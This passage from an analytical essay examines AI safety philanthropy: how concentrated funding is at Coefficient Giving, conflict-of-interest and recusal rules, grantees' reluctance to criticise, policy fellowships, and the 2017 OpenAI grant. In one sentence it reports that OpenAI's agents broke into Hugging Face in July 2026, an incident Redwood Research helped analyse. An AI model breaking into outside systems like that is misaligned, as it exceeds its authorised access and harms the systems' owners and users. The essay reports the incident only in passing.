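| SFF, 2025 | 88 | $34.3 million | $390,000 |
| SFF, 2026 main round | 115 | $63.1 million | $549,000 |
| LTFF, a period ending in April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | $37,000 |

The 2026 figures for Coefficient Giving come from its public database, which omits some of its largest grants. Manifund names three of these, the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute. They total about $240 million, as much as all 75 grants the database lists for the organisation's main AI fund so far in 2026. If they were included, Resolution alone would account for a third of the fund's total.

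The shares are smaller against the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Resolution's grant would be 16% of that. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI would together get about 30% if all three grants count towards 2026, or 25% if Resolution receives only its base grant.

The same calculation for the whole field would be less reliable. Manifund's funding database, introduced in *Announcing Trace*, covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. The average is about $1.6 million per recipient, which is not very informative when one grant can be a hundred times as large as another. The database also includes many animal welfare grants. Manifund relies mostly on AI to label the causes and makes its best guess for funders that do not report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it can itemise only 9% of an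 estimated $47 million.

Hits-based giving does not determine how much money one recipient should get. If a few projects do most of the good, a funder that can identify them should give them most of the money. But Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving relied on making many bets, and a funder that puts a sixth of its annual budget into one organisation has fewer chances to be right.

A large share for first-time recipients would not rule out insider funding, because new organisations can include people whom the funder or the field already knows. Open Philanthropy made 11 AI grants up to August 2017, all to organisations that were new to its AI programme. Nine of the 11 went to organisations that had never received an Open Philanthropy grant of any kind. One of those nine was OpenAI, which got 69% of the money and had staff who were Karnofsky's housemates and future in-laws. Resolution was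 also a new organisation in 2026, but Irving was already well known in the field.

### Ties that the funder used to publish

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy's public explanations of its grants often disclosed personal relationships. That month, GitHub user riceissa (2017) compiled a table of 202 grants and marked those with a disclosed tie. The table below groups them by field.

| Field | Grants | Grants with a disclosed tie | Share |
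|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Biosecurity | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Criminal justice reform | 64 | 6 | 9% |
| Animal welfare | 46 | 4 | 9% |
| All other fields | 68 | 8 | 12% |

The six AI grants with ties made up 83% of the AI money, or 46% excluding OpenAI. riceissa listed the people concerned in a companion file. Dewey, who ran the AI programme, had disclosed ties to four of the 11 recipients. Six named staff and advisers had ties to MIRI.

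This is good evidence for the claim about ties, at least in the programme's first two years. But the table does not distinguish close friendships from slight acquaintances, and the AI staff may have disclosed more than their colleagues. It also omits applicants whom Open Philanthropy turned down, so it would not show whether staff rejected many of their friends.

Defenders say that ties are unavoidable in a small field, and the table supports them to some extent. Criminal justice reform had many established organisations in 2017, so a programme officer could fund dozens of them without knowing anyone there. Few people worked on AI safety, and anyone who knew enough to judge the work had probably met most of them. This explains why ties exist, but not why a person with a tie should take part in the decision, unless nobody else is competent to make it.

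That exception was more plausible in 2016 than it is now. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, so those teams should usually include a competent colleague with no tie to the applicant.

Outsiders cannot repeat the count for later years because Open Philanthropy switched to disclosing relationships only internally. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for romantic relationships. But the change removed the evidence an outsider would need to test the charge of favouritism, just before the AI programme began to grow.

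### From disclosure to recusal

Karnofsky's 2016 argument against strict conflict-of-interest rules is strong against shutting friends out but much weaker against recusal. His example was a rule that barred his friends from advising him or asking for money. Recusal is normally much less restrictive. The friend may still apply, and the staff member may still explain what they know, but someone else decides.

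Other large foundations have stricter rules. Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars directors, advisers and staff from taking part in any decision in which they have a conflict. MacArthur Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest* also prohibits participation, except by people who work with a grantee at the foundation's written request. MacArthur's general counsel must report to the audit committee each year on every transaction that involved a conflict and what the foundation did about it.

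Coefficient Giving has moved some way towards these rules. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team consults the organisation's leaders and recommends one of several responses:

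- The investigator tells the other people approving the grant about the tie.
- An independent reviewer evaluates the grant.
- The investigator withdraws from the investigation altogether.

The choice depends on how close the tie is, how likely it is to bias the investigator or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Alternative reviewers are scarce in a specialised field where everyone knows everyone, so the rule is likely to be weakest in the fields where ties are most common.

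The policy also generally discourages staff from serving on grantees' boards and treats failure to disclose a conflict as a possible performance issue. This is an improvement on leaving everything to the decision-makers' judgment, but Coefficient Giving does not say publicly how often investigators recuse themselves.

A funder could report conflicts of interest without exposing anyone's private life. *COI policies for grantmakers*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests letting grantmakers say that they have a conflict and should not be involved, without having to explain it. It also suggests sorting ties into levels, with housemates and co-workers at "moderate" and close family and current partners at "high". The funder could publish the number of grants at each level and how many led to a recusal.

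### People with several roles

Rules that deal with one grant at a time are less useful when people move between funders, grantees and AI companies. The best-known example is Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy and then joined Anthropic, an AI company that his wife and brother-in-law had helped to found. People who may want a job at a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it, although his move does not show that any earlier grant was biased. Coefficient Giving's list of relationships includes former employers but not prospective ones, so investigators would have to report a possible future job under the general heading of other interests. The public summary of the policy sets no waiting period before a grantmaker may join an organisation they funded.

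Several people also hold different roles at once. Lightcone Commons is a grantmaking platform launched in 2026 and modelled on SFF's system. Manifund lists 15 evaluators for it, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF put about $2 million into the platform's first round. Two of the evaluators, Oliver Habryka (who also announced the platform) and Caleb Parikh, had helped write the LTFF's report on its own grants.

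SFF now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on grants that might do harm. It names four of them, including FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which have both received money from Open Philanthropy. SFF says the panel cannot approve or veto anything. At the OpenAI Foundation, a co-founder of OpenAI runs the team responsible for AI safety grants.

These arrangements bring in people who know the subject. But when one funder rejects an applicant, some of the same people may evaluate them at the next, so having several funders protects applicants less than it normally would.

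### Are insiders better judges?

A funder could favour people it knows without being unfair, because it can judge them more accurately. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 friends and 100 strangers apply, and that ten in each group have excellent projects. The investigator recognises 80% of the excellent projects among friends but only 50% among strangers, and mistakenly funds 10% of the weaker projects in each group. The table also includes a case in which favouritism leads the investigator to fund 20% of the friends' weaker projects.

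| Applicants | Excellent projects funded | Other projects funded | Share of grants that are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, no favouritism | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Friends, with favouritism | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Strangers | 5 | 9 | 36% |

In this example, friends get 17 grants and strangers get 14 even without favouritism, and an excellent stranger is much more likely to miss out than an equally good friend. The critics' prediction that equally strong strangers will do worse can therefore come true at an honest funder. Comparing how often the grants succeed would be more informative. In the example, friends' grants succeed more often than strangers' if the investigator merely knows more about friends, and less often if the investigator also favours them heavily. However, the better information could hide a milder bias.

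In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li tried to separate the two effects at the NIH. Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer's own area if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Closeness alone would be a poor test of bias, since reviewers may cite people because their work is good. But NIH committees have both permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones have more influence. Li could therefore compare applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The appendix reports that applicants cited by two reviewers were of statistically similar quality whether those reviewers were permanent, temporary or one of each. So if applicants cited by more permanent members did better, merit was unlikely to be the reason.

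Li found that reviewers were both biased in favour of projects in their own area and better informed about them. She estimated that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, so requiring impartial reviewers might lower the quality of NIH-funded research. She had reached much the same conclusion in a 2013 draft.

This is the best evidence for Karnofsky's position, but the support is only partial. Li measured how closely reviewers' work was related to applicants' work, and a reviewer who cites a paper has usually read it. A housemate or old friend may know an applicant's character well but know little about the research. Personal ties like these could bring at least as much bias as a shared subject, with less of the knowledge that offset it at the NIH.

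An NIH committee has many members, so one reviewer's bias affects only part of the score, while a typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Li studied people who had applied, so she could not measure the effect of a funder that never considers most strangers. Since the benefits of expertise only slightly outweighed the harm from bias, a modest increase in bias could reverse the result.

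Bias can also do harm that can't be seen by comparing existing applications. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their research and their applications. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she gave the example of a student from a minority or a rural institution who decides not to enter a field because it looks "clubby". AI safety funders say they need many more capable people, so discouraging them could hurt the funders' work even if they judge every application correctly.

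Nobody has repeated Li's comparison for AI safety, and it would be hard to do. Li could judge quality by later publications and citations, but in AI safety, citations come largely from the same small community, and funders sometimes treat one another's approval as a measure of success. For example, Manifund used Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution to calculate that its own grants to Timaeus had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget up to then ($5.2 million). If both funders share friends and assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence of merit.

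### Fellows in Washington

The charge became political in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It argued that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on the risk of an AI catastrophe at the expense of other concerns, possibly to the benefit of leading AI companies. Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter and called the influence covert.

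Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year government placements. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and Horizon wanted them to have better advice about the next technologies. Most of its fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology. The article also identifies Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder and an early backer of OpenAI.

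Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in the right-wing magazine The New American, reports that he said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows. The article also notes that federal legislation allows Horizon to pay fellows who work in the government.

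The reply answers the charge of direct control, but a funder can influence policy without it. If Open Philanthropy supported Horizon because the founders largely shared its staff's views on AI, and the founders then chose fellows who agreed with them, the fellows would tend to share the funder's views even if it selected none of them. A critic could test this by comparing the fellows' views and advice with those of technology fellows who had other sponsors. Politico's evidence shows that the fellows had access to policymakers, but not that they changed what policymakers did or that offices would have received more balanced advice without them.

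The critics also disagreed with the policies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji said Open Philanthropy was promoting a licensing system for advanced AI, and argued that it would entrench the dominance of the few companies able to comply. Licensing could have this effect even if all its supporters were sincere. The effect would be more troubling if the funder stood to profit, and Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic.

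Coefficient Giving has since tried to remove this kind of motive from its own investments. According to Manifund, it announced in October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that no financial interest can affect their funding of AI policy. The rule doesn't address friendships or shared beliefs, which made up most of what Politico described.

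In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the original article's charge against Horizon, which had received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy. It connected the fellows with the debate over restricting exports of advanced computer chips to China, but acknowledged that national security hawks tend to support the same restrictions. That makes it harder to attribute the policy to one donor's network, because the restrictions had powerful supporters whom the fellows did not need to persuade.

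### Who can apply

Open calls for proposals are the most direct way for grantmakers to reach people they do not know. The table uses Manifund's record of which funders were accepting applications on 1 November 2026 and its estimates of what each expects to give this year.

| Route open to a stranger | Funders | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General applications | SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $142 million | 8% |
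| Open calls for particular kinds of work | Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 54% |
| Neither | OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences | $710 million | 38% |

Someone with an unusual idea and no contacts can therefore apply to funders that supply about 8% of the money. Coefficient Giving's calls for applications could raise this share considerably, but it still finds most of its grants through its own research. Brooks gives a similar reason for creating grantmaking.ai: many small projects and independent researchers fall below the large funders' thresholds or outside their usual channels.

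Coefficient Giving has become more open to outside applicants since 2025. After its $40 million call for technical research, it invited proposals on AI governance until 25 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Request for Proposals*. By November it was accepting applications for training programmes, events and other field-building work, and promising decisions within three months. Project Tailwind also lets founders propose new organisations.

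An open call can still favour people who think like the funder. The governance call, a copy of which is on the grants website Granted AI, said that familiarity with the broad perspective behind the organisation's AI grants would probably improve applicants' chances, and it suggested some reading, including Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays. It also said that many strong applicants would probably disagree with most of the organisation's staff, who often disagreed with one another. Telling everyone what the staff believe is fairer than letting only insiders know. But a researcher who thinks the whole perspective is mistaken would have reason to doubt that applying was worth the effort.

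SFF accepts applications from anyone, but the easiest way in is to get a speculation grant, which guarantees a place in the next main round. About 40 people make these grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund reports SFF's estimate that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. An applicant therefore needs to convince only one of the 40, which helps unusual projects but is easier for someone who already knows one of them.

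The LTFF was more accessible. In the period its managers reviewed, it accepted 37% of applications, counting those rejected at first glance in the total, and its median response time was 29 days. Its successor is also always open to applications, according to EA Funds. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises fast funding and a tolerance for failed projects, because the managers expect a lot of new money to enter a field with too few organisations to use it.

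To find out whether strangers do as well as friends, funders would have to compare how often they fund each group among applicants of similar quality, and then compare how the projects turned out. A high acceptance rate or a large number of open calls is not enough to show this. Coefficient Giving could start with its open calls, because it has both the successful and the rejected applications, and its investigators already keep lists of the people they know.

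## Who is free to criticise the main funder?

As Reich pointed out, organisations that want another grant have little reason to criticise their funder. In AI safety the problem extends beyond current grantees, because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money. Almost anyone who knows the work well has a grant from it, is seeking one, or may want one later.

Their silence matters more because results are hard to measure. The funder learns that a grant was bad mainly from people who understand the work.

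### Why grantees might keep quiet

A dominant funder can discourage criticism without punishing anyone, because grantees act on what they fear, even if the funder may have no intention of retaliating. As an invented example, suppose a research group gets 70% of its $2 million budget from one funder. Its director thinks that harsh public criticism of the funder would raise the chance of losing that grant by 5 percentage points, an expected cost of $70,000 (0.05 × $1.4 million). The group would bear all of that cost, while the whole field would share the benefit of the criticism. If ten funders each supplied a tenth of the budget, the expected cost of offending one of them would be only $10,000.

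Silence is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people know enough to judge a grant, and four of them criticise it publicly. From that count alone, an outsider cannot tell whether ten people thought the grant was a mistake and six kept quiet, or 40 thought so and 36 kept quiet.

An anonymous survey could distinguish these cases, especially if someone other than the funder ran it and included rejected applicants. Nobody seems to have published one for AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from a few people with strong views.

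The 80,000 Hours guide to AI safety grantmaking opens by disclosing that Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the author's former employer. The disclosure is good practice, but it also shows how hard it is to find informed advice about the funder from someone with no ties to it.

One of the most outspoken named critics is Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven. He has said that Open Philanthropy stopped funding all of Lightcone's programmes except LessWrong. Moskovitz gave a different reason for keeping his distance from the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He said their norms of debate made room for people with fringe opinions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Habryka lost the funding because of his criticism.

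Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. But he guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that public criticism of Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through. He also had the impression that Moskovitz's decisions had had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's own staff. Moskovitz accepted this, and said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it. His acceptance is better evidence than a critic's complaint because he had no reason to exaggerate the problem, although he was relying on Habryka's account of how the staff felt.

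Lightcone has found some money elsewhere, including $238,000 raised through Manifund. Of that, $135,000 came from four people with grant budgets from Manifund. One of them, Lauren Mangla, wrote that Lightcone tends to have a harder time with "the usual suspects", and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. A critic can therefore survive without the main funder's support, but these sums are tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's grants.

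### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and said that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. Berger gave the example of research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. The announcement did not give a full list, but readers who knew some of the grantees said that the areas included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

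Berger apologised to grantees for the surprise and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder, especially for work on catastrophic risks, was "a structural risk". When Habryka claimed that staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial", but not necessarily that the change was huge, as Habryka had described it.

In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he felt responsible for whatever he funded. He had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust the staff's judgment by default. He complained that readers kept reducing his reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

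This was a kind of accountability, since the donors looked at what staff had done with their money, disliked some of it, and imposed a consequence. But the public could not see which grants Moskovitz thought had gone wrong or judge whether he was right. He declined to discuss specific decisions, saying he would "choose to be less legible instead", because any extra detail gave critics more to attack. The LTFF's candid write-ups had carried the same risk.

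One reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent grantmaker, which could then fund unusual work without involving the donors. Moskovitz had proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still blame him for the results. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people associated him with a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the man.

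By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed this withdrawal. It was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### Muehlhauser's clarifications

The policy work had already caused a public argument. Soon after the 2024 American election, Muehlhauser, whose team handled AI governance grants, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. One was that it avoided policy work even slightly right of centre. He said his team regularly recommended such work to funders.

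After a reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not mentioned Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than the rumour suggested, and that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, for such projects. He thought the shortage was of promising projects rather than money. Habryka answered that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices.

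Anyone planning a conservative policy group needed to know, before leaving a job to start it, that the largest donor might refuse to fund it. Applicants found out because readers pressed for an answer and a senior staff member gave one, which is evidence that public criticism of this funder can work.

The two also disagreed about how much other donors could compensate. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue. Later totals support Muehlhauser. Other donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they gave over $200 million in 2025, or about 20% of the little over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year. Habryka, however, wanted to exclude any money that donors would have given without the organisation's advice.

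The picture is less encouraging in AI safety, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the outside donors had given mostly to global health. In their recruiting appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expected Good Ventures alone to fund about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. An AI safety group that displeases Moskovitz and Tuna still has few other sources of large grants.

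### Habryka's argument

Habryka made his fullest case in April 2025 on a podcast co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. Projects, he said, had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation as well as good. Staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they would drop a project if explaining why it was safe took a long conversation.

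The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they read out at the end. Habryka also had an interest in the dispute, because his organisation had lost funding.

Part of his argument has support from the funder's side, where Berger had written in 2024 that staff would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited time. The claim that Moskovitz was motivated by reputation is more doubtful. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected that explanation as too simple. The reader tentatively suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for bad grants and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings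 while confirming the broad outline.

The effect on applicants is much the same whatever the motive. If they can't tell which topics or associates would trouble the donor, they may avoid more of them than necessary, and the donor would never learn about the proposals they didn't submit.

If Habryka is right about the effect, Open Philanthropy had partly abandoned one of Karnofsky's anti-principles, which was not to go out of its way to avoid controversy. A defender could answer that expected value should include every downside, and that a controversial grant might use up political influence that other grants need. This is reasonable, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to check, because only the donor knows how large those downsides are.

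Some listeners thought Habryka should not have spoken publicly. One called the episode a self-indulgent complaint, advised him "in private, be discreet!", and said the episode alone could be enough to explain why the funder had no interest in Lightcone. This was one person's view, not the funder's policy, but a grantee who read the comment would learn that at least some colleagues consider public criticism a good enough reason to lose support.

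### Staff who answer their critics

Open Philanthropy's staff have often replied to critics. After Sempere published a critical review of its criminal justice programme, which had spent about $200 million, staff thanked him for showing them a draft and answered several of his points in detail.

One concerned a jump in grants in 2019, when Open Philanthropy was starting to doubt that such programmes could match the best global health charities. Staff explained that their website recorded the full value of a multi-year grant in the year they made it. The programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and it had spent $24 million in 2019. Staff also told readers that if the episode made them trust the organisation's decisions less, "we think that's a good thing". Sempere accepted the accounting but still wondered why staff had made so many long grants that year.

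Another participant, Linch, thought it healthy to doubt the funder's reasoning but less healthy to doubt its intentions. Someone replied that discouraging people from voicing such doubts would not remove them, since everyone would guess that others privately shared them. The second view is more convincing where one funder is dominant, because the funder can correct a false suspicion only if somebody states it.

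There are other examples. Favaloro was answering a public critic when he conceded that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical AI safety funding. In July 2026 Berger debated Reich at an event described in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

These replies are evidence that the funder can tolerate criticism, but weaker evidence that its grantees feel free to criticise it. Reich, for instance, presumably does not need a grant from Coefficient Giving. A better test would be whether current grantees publish equally sharp criticism and then have their grants renewed.

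Muehlhauser shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. The list was a convenience sample of examples that were easy to find, and after a reader asked about it, two of the people on it turned out to have no funding from the organisation. It is still useful evidence that grantees speak freely about AI companies, but criticising the funder carries a different risk.

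### When the money comes from AI companies

Grantees may find it harder to speak freely about AI companies if those companies' shareholders become their main donors. Moskovitz already had a small conflict of this kind. According to Forbes India, he invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025. He and Tuna had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna said they also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

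The transfer removed the couple's chance of personal profit, but they still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because a higher share price gives them more money for causes they care about. However, in late 2025 the stake was equivalent to less than 3% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the foundation combined, so it was unlikely to dominate their decisions. Whether the original investment helped speed up AI development is a separate question.

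Berger told Smith that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. He was using a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. The figure covers every cause, and Berger said he had basically no idea how much of it would come to Coefficient Giving.

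Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Pollard (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the reported valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Dagens PS reported in a Swedish article, *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, that the shares had fallen below the listing price by the following Tuesday and that the founders can revoke their pledges.

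Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example was Redwood Research, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the incident after its agents broke into the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that such a group would not exist without philanthropy.

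Redwood's funding was a strength in this case. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a fortune made at Facebook, and its main donors had no shares in OpenAI to protect. An analyst who got most of their income from OpenAI would have had much more reason to soften their criticism. The worry is that by the time of later investigations, a group like Redwood might get most of its budget from people whose wealth is in AI shares.

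Suppose such a group has a budget of $10 million and gets 60% of it from these donors, who give a fixed share of their wealth each year. If AI shares fell by 40%, the group would lose $2.4 million, or 24% of its budget. A serious accident could cause such a fall and also create more work for investigators, so the group would have to lay off staff when the public most needed them.

A single report is unlikely to change the value of a trillion-dollar company much, so the donors would have little financial reason to suppress it. Loyalty may be a bigger problem, because people who have spent years at Anthropic may sincerely believe it is more careful than its rivals. They might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI and doubt an equally harsh one on their former employer. Smith noted the hostility between the two companies' chief executives and a perception that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic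 Foundation", which Berger denied.

Donors can reduce the financial part of this dependence by selling shares early and diversifying. They can also pay several years of a grant upfront, so that neither a market crash nor a report the donor dislikes can interrupt the work.

### Will new donors bring new judges?

New donors could make criticism safer if they judged projects for themselves. A researcher who offended Coefficient Giving could then apply to someone else. But if the new donors all follow one adviser, a critic who loses the adviser's confidence may lose every donor.

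The new donors seem likely to share much of the existing outlook. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, cites a Financial Times report that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to give away 10%. Coefficient Giving offers free advice to large donors, and its staff say they already advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. The forum user jenn expects a significant share of the AI industry's new donations to go to the broader effective altruism community.

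Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the new money will arrive in a political field too narrow to use it well. He describes Washington's AI safety groups as few and "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking". His example is a draft bill by members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have created a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

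Leicht liked the draft and admits that this biases him. He objects that donors who prefer a different strategy from the groups' have almost nobody to fund, though he does not blame the groups for choosing one, since any one organisation has to. The largest groups attract money, use it to build a record and connections, and then attract more. He wants donors to prepare a portfolio of organisations with different allies and tactics. His subject is political advocacy, but researchers have the same problem if every new donor funds whichever groups Coefficient Giving has already made large.

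Some people are trying to widen the choice of funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka discusses his plans for a better version of SFF's process, and Austin Chen describes Surplus, his new incubator for software projects. Another grantmaker, in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, would fund only work that might delay or avert a superintelligence with the wrong goals, or help a safe one to arrive first. This is much narrower than Coefficient Giving's approach, so the two would probably disagree about many applicants. But Habryka, Chen and this grantmaker all belong to the same small community, and a critic who rejects its shared assumptions might have no more success with them than with Coefficient Giving.

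Nobody can yet tell where most of the new money will go. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so they still have a few months to choose their advisers.

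## What did the $30 million grant to OpenAI achieve, and who has checked?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory little more than a year old. The grant is a useful test of the accountability objections because Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance how it would judge the result.

### What the funder hoped to buy

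Open Philanthropy (2017) promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money, although it thought general support would probably do some good by itself.

OpenAI originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership. Good Ventures recorded the grant as general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including capabilities work, which took up most of OpenAI's time.

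Open Philanthropy justified the grant by forecasting that, if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to become extraordinarily important and have far more influence than organisations that only worked on the risks. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to be close to a laboratory that employed top researchers and was trying to build such AI, and it judged, relying largely on its technical advisers, that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

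Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, which was far from obvious in 2017. That importance made influence over OpenAI worth having, but it doesn't show that the grant bought any. It also means any harm the grant did could have been large.

Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant by saying it was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of very large impact. It added that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking". Its public explanation was about 1,700 words, little more than half the length of its explanation for the first MIRI grant, a grant one-sixtieth the size.

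### Two advisers in the same house

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's disclosure was candid, but it did not say whether the technical advisers it consulted about the grant included the two who worked for OpenAI, or whether Karnofsky had recused himself from the decision. Under the rules he had described a year earlier, he and Tuna both had to approve every grant, so he would have been approving money for his housemates' employer and a board seat for himself.

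The ties do not prove that Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI for the wrong reasons. There were few laboratories of this kind, and DeepMind, which Google already owned, had much less need for a foundation's money. Open Philanthropy counted the informal relationships as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. They probably did help, but they also made it harder for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI impartially.

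### Was $30 million a lot of money for OpenAI?

Some people thought that Open Philanthropy had got its OpenAI board seat cheaply, because $30 million was small next to the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was the public support of a leading AI safety funder. He feared that people deciding where to give a year later would take the grant as an endorsement.

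A commenter saw no evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it had famous founders and was hiring all the people it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI might not yet have the money pledged to it, so $30 million might be a large share of what it could spend. Hoffman found this plausible but not reassuring. He believed that OpenAI's mission increased the danger from AI, so he thought a grant that substantially enlarged the organization would be a strange way to promote safety.

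OpenAI's tax filings show that the second commenter was right. The first three columns of figures in the table come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The last column assumes that OpenAI received $10 million from Open Philanthropy in each calendar year from 2017 to 2019.

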